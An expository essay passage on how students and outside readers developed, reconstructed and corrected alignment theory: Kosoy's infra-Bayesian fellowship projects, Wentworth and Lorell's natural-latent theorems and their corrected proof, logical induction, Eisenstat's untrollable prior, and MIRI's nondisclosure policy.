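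Kosoy later added a note that the 2025 programme would not happen for lack of funding, and suggested PIBBSS to anyone who wanted her as a mentor. The 2026 fellowship ran from June to September in London, and another organisation paid the stipends ($4,000 a month, plus help with housing). Kosoy's part of it had the same kind of project list and end product. She told applicants that exceptional fellows might get a further paid position at CORAL, her research group, if there was money.

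It is too soon to judge what Kosoy's 2026 fellows produced. One result from that summer's fellowship, by Mikhail Mironov, concerns algorithmic information theory, a field the LTA draws on. But Cole Wyeth posed the problem, and the result contributes to a different research programme, so it is not evidence about Kosoy's programme.

### A logic for infra-Bayesian hypotheses

In July 2023 a group of MATS scholars published *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which develops an idea from Kosoy's short posts. AIXI favors simple hypotheses, with simplicity measured by the length of a computer program. An infra-Bayesian version of AIXI needs a similar measure for hypotheses that are sets of distributions. Kosoy suggested describing each hypothesis in a logical language and using the length of the description.

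The scholars give a small example of a world with two states, which the agent can see, and two actions, one that keeps the current state and one that switches to the other. Each state has probability 1/2 at the start, and one sentence of the logic specifies this. Eight more specify whether each combination of action, current state and next state is a transition that happens. The whole hypothesis takes nine sentences, and a world that needed ninety would get a much smaller prior weight.

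For this to work, every expression in the language needs a mathematical meaning. A statement about some type of thing, such as a state of the world, stands for a set of measures, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. If the set contains a measure, it also contains all smaller ones. "A and B" stands for the overlap of two such sets, and "A or B" for the smallest suitable set that contains both. Kosoy wanted a higher-order logic, which also allows statements about statements. The set of all possible statements must then be a space of the same kind as the original, and operations such as "and" must be allowed maps on it. The natural requirement is that these maps be continuous, so that a small change in A or B makes only a small change in "A and B".

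"And" fails this continuity requirement. The statements "it is 0" and "it is 1/n", about a number between 0 and 1, contradict each other for every n, so joining them with "and" always gives a false statement. As n grows, the second statement approaches "it is 0". But "it is 0 and it is 0" is not a contradiction, so the meaning of the combined statement jumps at the limit. "For all" has a similar problem, although "or" and "there exists" are continuous.

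The problem cannot arise on a finite set, because distinct points there cannot be arbitrarily close together. But a coin has only two outcomes and infinitely many possible biases, so there are infinitely many statements about even the simplest finite type. The problem therefore arises at the next level in a logic that makes statements about statements.

Kosoy had apparently already noticed the lack of continuity, since the scholars say they are trying to fix issues mentioned in her sketch. Some of the repairs they tried relaxed the continuity requirement. Others "blurred" the statements, so that "it is 1/n" also gives some weight to nearby numbers and neighbouring statements overlap.

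| Repair | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Allow discontinuous maps | Translating a statement in two steps can give a different result from translating it in one |
| Allow only jumps in one direction (upper semicontinuous maps) | The same problem, with an explicit counterexample |
| Blur the statements and allow only maps that never increase distances | "And" can increase distances |
| Blur them and let maps increase distances by a limited factor | The factors multiply when maps are combined, so no limit above 1 survives |
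| Blur them and let maps increase distances by any finite factor | Two-step translation fails again |
| Measure distances between pairs differently | The map that sends x to the pair (x, x), which the logic needs, increases distances |
| Blur them more | "And" increases distances by less, but still increases them |

A map from one type to another should translate statements about the second type into statements about the first. If the map is discontinuous, the translated set may lack some of its limit points, and one then has to add them. Adding them after the first step of a two-step translation can bring in measures that a direct translation would not include.

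None of the repairs gave a working higher-order logic, as the scholars say in their introduction. A weaker version, which covers only finite sets and does not allow statements about statements, works for all their examples, including the nine-sentence one. They could not tell whether the remaining problem was a technicality or a sign of something deeper.

Kosoy had only mentioned the difficulty, and the post records several approaches to it that fail. Someone who thinks of allowing discontinuous maps can now find out in a few minutes why that doesn't work. The scholars also proved that blurring makes "and" continuous, which a successor could build on. They did not prove that a higher-order logic is impossible, and another choice of spaces might still work. An infra-Bayesian AIXI could also be defined without this logic, by measuring the length of programs that consult an unknown oracle and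 having one hypothesis contain the results for every possible oracle.

The post drew only two comments, a question about the term "inclusion mapping" and its answer. The scholars advised most readers to skip the part about failed repairs, though that part would save a successor the most time.

### What a learner can guarantee

David Matolcsi, another MATS scholar, wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post that explains its subject well. He says none of its theorems are his. They come from the academic literature or Kosoy's writings, and he adds proofs and his own examples of the limits of infra-Bayesian learning.

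One of Matolcsi's theorems is that any class of bandits, the slot-machine problems of the previous section, is learnable. A class of environments is learnable if some family of strategies has regret that shrinks towards zero in every one of them as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. He reduces the problem to finite classes, using the theorem that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. For a finite class, the agent usually plays the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the best arm eventually has the best average, and the loss from trying the others becomes negligible.

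He then shows how little this guarantees if the real environment is not a bandit. Suppose that one action is always worse than the other, and that the agent also sees a 0 or a 1 after each turn. It follows an odd strategy, which is to play the bad action as long as the observations alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on) and to switch to the good one for ever after the first exception. If the observations are really fair coin flips, the agent plays the bad action only twice on average:

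1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Other bandits also break the pattern quickly, so the strategy has low regret in every bandit. But in a world where the observations alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include alternating sequences doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could instead have a weakness for another sequence, such as the one with a 1 in every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 and so on) and a 0 elsewhere. No environment with finitely many hidden states is likely to produce that sequence for long, but a real environment might. Matolcsi concedes that the example seems contrived, because it is unclear why an agent would have this weakness, but he argues that low regret within the class does not rule it out.

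Kosoy's theory is supposed to help with this difficulty. In February 2023, after months of learning the subject from Kosoy, Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brought the question closer to an answer. His assessment was more candid than most introductions about what readers had at the time, but it no longer describes the current theory because it predates Kosoy's thesis and her later work with Appel.

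Matolcsi also wrote a less technical companion, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. The MATS page for Kosoy's track linked to it as a source of criticism, so prospective students could read a former student's doubts before they applied. On LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index page, the review has 109 points, the post with the theorems has 9, and *Infra-Bayesian Logic* has 15. Points measure popularity rather than usefulness, but a student who wants recognition will notice that the review has far more of them.

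### Whether more people help

These projects bear on the disagreement between Soares and Kosoy over whether alignment researchers "stack". If a theory depends on finding the right concepts, each step may have to wait for the one before, and then ten people are hardly faster than one. Kosoy thought her own problems allowed parallel work, and she was confident enough to announce in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that she would put considerable effort into recruiting. She hoped this would speed up progress by a significant factor.

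The student projects support her on the narrower point. Matolcsi's writing on performance guarantees did not depend on a working higher-order logic, nor did work on the logic depend on his examples. By February 2025 Kosoy could link to five pieces by former MATS scholars as models for new participants. The public record understates what the students did, because in October 2023 the piece she considered most impressive from the 2022 cohort was still unpublished.

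But the projects were only partly parallel, because they all depended on Kosoy. She chose the topics, supplied the ideas, held the weekly calls and read the drafts. In 2025 she still expected to do most of the mentoring personally, so her time limits how many students can take part. Roughly as Soares would predict, the main learning theorems of 2024 and 2025 came from Kosoy and Appel, who had been working on the theory since 2020.

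Few students seem to have kept working on the agenda. By October 2023, one scholar from the 2022 cohort had a long-term position on it. Yegreg posted a project from a MATS research sprint in February 2023 and published a long article on quantum mechanics in Kosoy's framework a year later. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists four posts by Matolcsi, all from February and April 2023.

The students are at least as likely to have left for lack of money as for lack of useful work, so low retention is not good evidence for Soares's claim. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for a grant to hire a third researcher for CORAL, but she raised $0, according to the funding site Manifund. Her LessWrong profile also lists two job advertisements and a prize with a "fast track" to research from 2022 alone, so she had been trying to recruit well before the 2025 programme fell through. Soares's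 claim is about what additional researchers would contribute, and Kosoy has rarely been able to pay any for more than a few months. The fifteen people who implemented infra-Bayesianism without her in 2026 are better evidence that others can make progress on their own, though they applied the theory rather than extending it.

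## Natural abstractions, reconstructed and corrected by outsiders

John Wentworth publishes early, in many short LessWrong posts, and often gives only a proof sketch. Outsiders have contributed to his agenda mostly by working out what the posts claim and checking whether it is true.

The agenda starts from his natural abstraction hypothesis, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* gives in his own words. It holds that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is a summary of much lower dimension than the system itself, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. For instance, someone standing next to a tank of gas needs to know its temperature and pressure, but not the position of each molecule. The hypothesis also holds that many kinds of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. If so, an AI system's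 concept of a tree or a person should correspond to a human one, which would make it much easier to tell the system what people want.

### Two batches of coin flips

A natural latent is Wentworth's mathematical candidate for such a summary. Suppose someone flips a coin 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon, and its bias could be anything from 0 to 1. If 70 of the morning flips are heads, they should expect about 70 heads in the afternoon. But if they already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the morning flips tell them nothing more about the afternoon. The bias therefore meets the first condition for a natural latent, called mediation, because the two batches are independent once the bias is known.

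The second condition is redundancy, which means that either batch reveals the bias about as well as both together. The first batch gives about 2.7 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds only about half a bit. If X₁ and X₂ are the batches and Λ is the bias, the conditions are:

Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

Redundancy: I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B to someone who already knows C, and ε is the permitted error. For the coin, the mediation error is zero and each redundancy error is about half a bit.

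Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call this a stochastic natural latent. It can include details that neither batch reveals, such as the fifth decimal place of the bias. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduces a stricter version, in which each batch alone must almost determine Λ. The redundancy conditions become H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H measures the remaining uncertainty about Λ. Rounding the bias to "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" might satisfy these conditions, but mediation then fails, because even among coins that mostly land heads, 95 heads in the morning still predict more heads in the afternoon than 55 do.

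The stricter version is useful because it lets two agents translate between their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose Alice's variable is fixed by either batch, and Bob's makes the batches independent. Once Bob's variable is known, Alice's is a function of each of two independent batches, so it can only be a constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's, whatever else the two agents disagree about. The argument fails if Alice's variable is only stochastic, because she could attach an unrelated coin toss to it without violating the conditions, and nothing in Bob's model would predict the toss.

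### The 2023 reconstruction

Wentworth's agenda was hard to assess before any of it appeared in a paper, because each of his posts supplied a small piece and most of the definitions, theorems and proofs were informal. In *Natural Abstractions* (March 2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner tried to explain what the posts amounted to as a whole.

Jenner worked out the breakdown into key claims. One is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Another, which they named the Redundant Information Hypothesis, is that abstractions are well described as functions of redundant or conserved information. Separating the two was useful because the first could be true even if Wentworth's mathematics describes it incorrectly.

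They also formally proved results that Wentworth had only sketched. Chan proved the Telephone theorem, which concerns information passed along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. Information about the first variable can only be lost along the way, and in the limit whatever survives is carried by perfectly conserved quantities. Lang proved a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The classical theorem says, roughly, that if a fixed number of statistics can summarise any number of independent samples, then the samples come from a distribution in the exponential family. Coin flips are an example, since the number of heads summarises them. Wentworth wanted a version that did not require the samples to be independent and identically distributed, so that he could describe natural abstractions in exponential-family form.

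Some of the claims had no proof to reconstruct. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that several central claims lacked theoretical support, and that the results did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions. They also doubted that the theoretical approach was a good way to test whether different minds learn similar abstractions, and saw a worrying sign in the slow progress since Wentworth had announced the project almost two years earlier.

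Wentworth basically agreed about the missing support. He admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in one passage, and explained that for a while he had treated "deterministic constraints" as if they implied "low-dimensional", because of intuitions from physics. In hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general. A chain of perfect copies, for example, conserves everything and so does not reduce the dimension at all. The mistake matters because "much lower-dimensional" is part of the hypothesis itself. A reader of the posts could have noticed the missing step, but only Wentworth could say that he had relied on an intuition from physics instead.

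He defended his informality, however, arguing that a researcher who does not yet know the right formalism should sketch at the level they think they know. This is a reasonable way to do research, since premature definitions can waste a lot of effort, but it left three other people to find out which sketches could be turned into proofs.

### A $500 conjecture

By 2025 Wentworth and Lorell were stuck on a question about natural latents. Stochastic latents are more general, but deterministic ones are easier to work with. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the choice hardly matters, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error of roughly ε. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and said that an error of 2ε or 3ε would be fine.

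The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible pairs of values then fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Only the approximate case is hard, where the blocks are no longer fully separate.

Readers' replies did not settle the question. Most of their ideas for proofs involved grouping similar values of Λ. One reader got stuck on the simplest test case, two flips of a coin, because no single method of grouping the values switched over at the right point. Another searched for counterexamples and found distributions in which every deterministic latent they tried had more than five times the stochastic error, but could not rule out a better latent.

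On 22 August Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved it themselves. Their post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), gave a proof with an error of at most 9ε. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected the result to be foundational for basically all of their later work on natural latents. One reader congratulated them but admitted having worried that the agenda was making no progress on its core ideas. The reader added that this might be unfair if unpublished research made the earlier results look more important.

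The paper on translation between agents followed on 4 September. The accompanying post, also called *Natural Latents*, described its authors' paper from about a year earlier as "mediocre", mainly because it used stochastic latents and needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. They thought the new theorem let them use deterministic latents without loss of generality.

### A counterexample that looked like a rounding error

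The proof relied on a result they had posted shortly before, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the coin example, resampling means randomly drawing a new value of the bias from those that are plausible given only the afternoon's flips. Once you know the afternoon's flips, the morning's add no information about the new value, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other condition still holds with at most nine times the original error.

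They measured errors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the cost of making predictions with a distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

KL divergence does not behave like a distance, so the proof had to relate it to one. It first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors must hold for all errors. For tiny errors, the proof then approximated KL divergence by the square of an ordinary distance. Three steps of length at most √ε separate the two distributions being compared, so the distance between them is at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

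One reader, who said that everything else made sense, was "kinda suspicious" of the shrinking step because it felt like magic. In October Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, studying the proof in a project at the research group Dovetail, showed that the step did not work. The approximation requires the *ratio* of each outcome's probabilities under P and Q to be close to 1. Suppose P gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.1. Shrinking both a hundredfold gives 0.005 and 0.001, which are close together but still differ by a factor of five.

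Harwood and Gillen had found a counterexample before they found the mistake. In it, the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two old errors. Soon they and the original authors had examples in which this ratio grew without limit.

Those examples have several parameters, but the failure also occurs in a simpler case. Suppose there is a small probability b that a machine is sound and its alarm rings, and the same probability that the machine is faulty and the alarm rings. Otherwise the machine is sound and the alarm is silent. Let X₁ be the result of a perfectly reliable inspection, X₂ the alarm, and Λ whether the machine is faulty. The inspection determines Λ. The alarm also determines Λ when it is silent, but when it rings the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so the only redundancy error is 2b bits.

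Now resample Λ from the alarm. Every time it rings, a coin toss decides whether the new variable is "faulty" or "sound". After half of the false alarms the new variable will be "faulty" even though the inspection found nothing wrong. Someone who knew only the result of the inspection would have given this a probability of about b/2, and KL divergence penalises surprises by the logarithm of their improbability. The new error is therefore roughly ½ b log₂(1/b), which gets worse relative to 2b as b shrinks:

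| Probability b | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 5.1 |
| One in a trillion | 10.1 |
| One in a trillion trillion | 20.0 |

(The theorem assumed that every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, so strictly there should also be a much smaller chance that the machine is faulty and the alarm silent. This hardly changes the numbers.)

Violations that appear only at such tiny probabilities look like rounding errors. One of the pair said he was "totally convinced" that they were, and spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. By then they had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They believed the counterexample only after recalculating it with arbitrary-precision software. That software turned out to have a bug, and they switched to another program. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood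 and Gillen, 2026), they found the flaw after about 20 hours and then spent several days making sure of it.

Wentworth and Lorell had also seen similar counterexamples and taken them for numerical errors. Their post did not mention them and instead showed a plot suggesting that the true factor was about 8. The omission is understandable, because experienced researchers often dismiss odd numerical results and are usually right to. But the counterexamples were the most useful thing the two knew and had not written down, because one sentence about them would have told readers where to look.

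### Repairs

Wentworth and Lorell posted updates under the criticism. In the first, they doubted that the flaw was fatal, but they were soon more than 80% confident that it was fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. They tried other measures of error and made a more general conjecture, which Lorell then refuted numerically. With help from an AI model, they proved a weaker result in KL divergence. If one forces a distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from forcing each separately.

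On 31 October, about two weeks after the criticism, Lorell published a repaired resampling theorem that used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Because M is at least half of P and half of Q, no single surprise can cost more than one bit, and the logarithm that caused the trouble with the alarm does no harm. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so the geometric argument needs no approximation. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the original redundancy errors and ε_m the mediation error. If one resamples from X₁, one redundancy error becomes zero and the other two errors satisfy:

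New redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

New mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_m)²

If the original errors all equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same factor as in the failed theorem. But Lorell and Wentworth had used KL divergence in nearly all their previous work, and he said they weren't sure whether to switch everything over. The repaired theorem did not by itself restore the larger result about deterministic latents, which stayed open in its original form.

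Harwood and Gillen kept working on that result. In an early update, Harwood pointed out that two crude deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is I(X₁; X₂), the information the variables share. The other copies one variable, and its only error is the uncertainty about that variable given the other. If they could show that every stochastic latent has an error comparable to that of the better of these two, the conjecture would follow.

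In January 2026 Harwood and Gillen reported that they almost had a proof for two binary variables with even odds. The deterministic error in that case was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic error, and tens of hours of automated searching had found nothing worse for slightly larger variables. They also described the approaches that had failed. A reader then showed that the crude latents could not be enough in general. The counterexample is two strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, but both crude latents have an error of k bits.

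### What early publication cost

The flawed proof stood for about eight weeks. During that time its authors published a paper whose claim to generality depended on it, closed the bounty, and planned to rewrite their other work around deterministic latents. The paper's argument about translation between agents still holds, because it concerns latents that are already deterministic, but they had to add a notice that the supporting proof had failed. Harwood and Gillen had meant to attempt the bounty but ended up studying the invalid proof instead.

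However, the error would probably have taken much longer than eight weeks to find if Wentworth and Lorell had only announced the theorem. An outsider could then have tested only the conclusion, which appears to be true, since Harwood and Gillen later searched for a counterexample and found none. They caught the error because the post stated the intermediate step precisely enough to test on a computer. It is less clear that a journal would have done better than a forum post, because these two careful readers had accepted every step before their numerical results contradicted one.

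Wentworth and Lorell also have a better record of reporting failures than one might expect from the suppressed numerical results. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* they published a counterexample to a result they had hoped for, that a latent that is natural for one agent should remain natural for another with almost the same beliefs. The 2025 posts still carry notices of what went wrong, and the bounty post now has "Nope, nevermind." after its announcement of the solution.

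The 2023 reconstruction illustrates a different problem. Publishing a complete argument early lets others correct it, but when an agenda appears as dozens of partial arguments, readers mostly have to interpret it, which takes longer and may lead them to a wrong reading. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to decide what the agenda claimed before they could criticise it. If Wentworth had waited until the posts were complete, the three would have had an easier text to work from, though perhaps not for many years.

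### A correct proof that is hard to read

Harwood and Gillen had suggested in January that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof, written in Lean by AI models after about a month of experiments with them. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant C times the total error of any stochastic latent. The proof gives C = 1771.

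A computer had checked every step of the proof, but someone still had to check that the theorem in the file was the intended one. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. Such a mismatch did occur when a contributor used AI to extend the result to more than two variables. After posting the extension, he noticed that he had proved a bound for latents that can be recovered from all the variables but one, when he had wanted natural latents that can be recovered from any single variable. He later added the missing case.

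Other contributors reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one produced a Lean proof that it cannot be below 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. The constant matters little in applications where the errors are almost zero, but a proof that gave a value close to 2 would probably explain much more about why the theorem is true.

There is little explanation of the new proof so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, joking that it was unfit even for impolite company, and said he had not gone over its internals very carefully. In 2025, he and Wentworth could explain each step of their earlier proof, and had learned from it that certain optimal latents have a surprisingly simple structure, but one step was false. The new proof is much more reliable, but a student who wants to extend the theory will learn less from reading it. Lorell next wants a smaller constant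 and a simpler proof, ideally one that shows how to construct the latent.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the wider research area, including related approaches such as Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation. People who know the problem well disagree about how much the new theorem matters. Wentworth and Lorell had expected it to support nearly everything they did next, but one of the people who worked on improving it in 2026 thought it was not particularly important for the agenda compared with "lots of other stuff", which he did not specify.

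## Results of Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat written up by colleagues

Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the mathematical foundations of AI alignment. They had colleagues there who already knew the problems and could write about the results, whereas Wentworth's readers had to reconstruct his theory from posts.

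### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant's best-known result concerns beliefs about mathematics. An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives each theorem a probability of 1 before anybody has proved it, which no real reasoner can do. In *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper of more than a hundred pages, Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that must form beliefs about statements they have not yet proved or refuted.

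"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner buys and sells shares at its current price. Each day a theorem prover may add to the list of proved statements, and the prices may change. A trader is a rule for buying and selling, and it is efficient if a computer can work out its trades quickly. A trader exploits the prices if its profits could grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

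Suppose the reasoner always prices a conjecture at $0.60 and its negation at $0.50. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and will owe exactly $1, whichever is true. Doing this every day for a thousand days makes $100 without any risk, so the reasoner must eventually make the two prices add up to $1. The reasoner must also learn from patterns. If it keeps charging $0.30 for statements like "the billionth digit of π is 7", and the digits behave as if they were random, a trader who sells these shares makes an average of 20 cents on each one. The price has to fall towards $0.10, even though nobody has calculated the digits.

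*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a much shorter account, states the main theorem in one sentence: for any theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. The proof combines all efficient traders into a single "trading firm" and caps each trader's losses. The reasoner then sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing that day and its total gains never exceed a fixed bound. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, which contradicts this bound.

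A specialist might well call that last step obvious, but the 2016 paper checks it in stages. A trader may join the firm late, but it has missed only finitely many trades, which could have changed its total by at most a fixed amount. The paper then shows that the trader can still make unlimited profits on some fixed budget. None of this is deep, but an outsider who knew only the idea of the firm would have to work it out.

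Writing the paper also left its five authors less confused than when they started, according to one of them, Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. But he apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him beforehand, and he kept meeting people who had read some of MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for the research.

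### A prover who tells only the truth

Logical induction's prices are not exactly a Bayesian's probabilities, and Abram Demski wanted to know whether a Bayesian could do as well. His first answer, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, was discouraging, because someone who chooses the order in which a Bayesian learns theorems can push its belief in many statements up or down as far and as often as they like without saying anything false.

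To lower the probability of a statement A, the troll looks for a statement B that A implies and that the Bayesian thinks unlikely if A is true. The troll then proves "A implies B". This rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, so the odds on A are multiplied by P(B | A):

New odds on A = old odds on A × P(B | A)

If A starts at 50% and P(B | A) is 0.4, a proof that A implies B lowers A to 29%. A second such proof lowers it to 14%, and after five it is at 1%. Proofs of surprising consequences of "not A" raise it again. One reader compared this to losing some faith in the axiom of choice on learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original.

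The troll never runs out of suitable statements. If it did, every provable B would have a probability of at least one half given A, and every refutable B would have a probability of at most one half. Apart from ties, the Bayesian's probabilities would then give an algorithm that separates provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no such algorithm exists.

Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski had posted by the start of February 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, major parts of which he "cribbed from Sam's notes". The method gives every sentence some positive probability μ of being drawn, then imagines drawing sentences one after another, skipping any that contradicts the earlier ones by simple true-or-false logic. Demski had used almost the same process some years before. Eisenstat's new idea, about which Demski wrote "Why didn't I think of that?", was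 to treat the sequence as the order in which the prover announces its theorems.

A Bayesian with this prior learns both that "A implies B" is true and that it was the next sentence drawn. The troll's strategy fails because, however many implications it has proved, A itself could always be drawn next. So the probability of A never falls below μ(A) until somebody refutes A, and for the same reason it never rises above 1 − μ(not A) until somebody proves A.

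The beliefs also converge, even about a statement ψ that nobody will ever prove or refute. The argument uses a large finite set of sentences that includes ψ. After some time, the prover will have announced every logical connection within the set that it ever will. A later theorem can then affect ψ only through sentences outside the set, and the imagined process will almost certainly draw ψ or its negation before any of those outside sentences.

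A reader could not at first follow the last step and posted a more careful proof. One chooses the set so large that the chance of drawing anything outside it is less than μ(ψ) × ε/2. The chance that ψ comes up before any outside sentence is then at least

μ(ψ) / (μ(ψ) + μ(ψ) × ε/2) = 1 / (1 + ε/2) > 1 − ε/2

With μ(ψ) = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, an outside sentence comes up less than once in 10,000 draws, and ψ is drawn first at least 99% of the time. The same reader pointed out that Demski's wording was imprecise, because theorems within the set may indirectly settle a sentence outside it. The proof passed through three people, and the third added a step that the first two had thought was clear enough.

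The better-known version is Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a set of hand-drawn slides he made for a reading group and posted on 20 March 2018. It explains why ordinary Bayesians are trollable before introducing Eisenstat's solution. One reader who had understood the technical post thought the pictures were much more fun. Another, who was not well versed in the mathematics, got a useful gist without feeling tricked into thinking they understood more than they did.

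The slides referred to logical truth where Demski seems to have meant provability, and one reader got stuck on an argument that fails if the two differ. Other readers cleared this up in the comments and explained limits of the result that the slides had left implicit. The prior always treats the next sentence as drawn from the same fixed distribution, so it can't detect that a prover is being selective. And since the values of μ add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a floor above, say, one in a thousand. A troll can still move its victim's belief in any of the others across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard.

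### MIRI stops publishing by default

Eight months after the slides, on 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless somebody decided to release them. Soares called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research. MIRI had begun writing software to test its ideas, partly to find an alternative to current machine learning that people could understand and direct more easily. Soares had no plans to publish the technical details soon.

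One of his reasons was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would. His example of a safe result was interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes no computation faster, so someone who discovered it could safely tell everybody. Probability theory cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's work was like probability theory, publishing it might do harm, and it could take years to find out.

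This worry also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose implications they had not yet checked. They thought more freely in closed rooms and on retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. Soares admits that some of the fears may have been paranoid, and his colleague Anna Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was harmless before releasing it. But even an unreasonable fear of publication may make a researcher hold back, and the new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was safe to publish.

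Soares also thought that exposition took time from research and that outsiders gained little from half-finished ideas. Michael Faraday, he wrote, recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to three lines of equations. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. The comparison supports the policy less than Soares suggests, because Maxwell worked out the equations by reading Faraday, and only someone MIRI already trusted could have done the same with its unpublished work. If writing up logical induction made its authors less confused, exposition is partly research, and an institute that gives it low priority loses some of that benefit.

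Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and to judge recruits, outside researchers would get fewer ideas from it and give it less feedback, and donors would see less of what they were paying for. Readers commenting on Bensinger's link to the announcement, *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), added that beginners would suffer too. A student who hoped to work at MIRI in five years would have less to practise on, and one commenter thought dedicated readers would use even rough scraps. Another, who was planning a dissertation on closely related problems, disliked the idea of duplicating MIRI's existing insights, though he understood the reasons for the policy. A third thought the policy very bad for building up the field but sensible for an institute that wanted only to make research progress. One supporter of the policy worked on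 biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some defences publicly because it might give people ideas for attacks.

In the announcement, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, or "at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into papers. A student working on the problem in 2018 thus knew that a solution existed but did not know what it was.

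At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new directions had not worked out as hoped. Secrecy hurts outsiders most when research fails, because an institute has little reason to write up a failure, while a successful theory will probably come out eventually. The secrecy policy did not stop all publication, and Garrabrant's next major idea was public within a few months.

### Two bits and their XOR

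Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to reason about time and causation. A finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with variables, called factors, such that choosing a value for every factor picks out exactly one outcome. The smallest interesting example has the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and its factors are the first bit, X, and the second bit, Y. A third variable, Z, is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

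The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X's history is just X, Y's is just Y, and Z's contains both X and Y. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap, as with X and Y. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so X comes before Z.

If both bits are fair coin flips, X and Z are also statistically independent, because the first bit alone gives no information about whether the two differ. But this is a coincidence that depends on Y being fair. If Y is 1 with probability 0.9, then Z is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 0, and with probability 0.1 when X is 1. X and Y stay independent whatever the bias of either coin.

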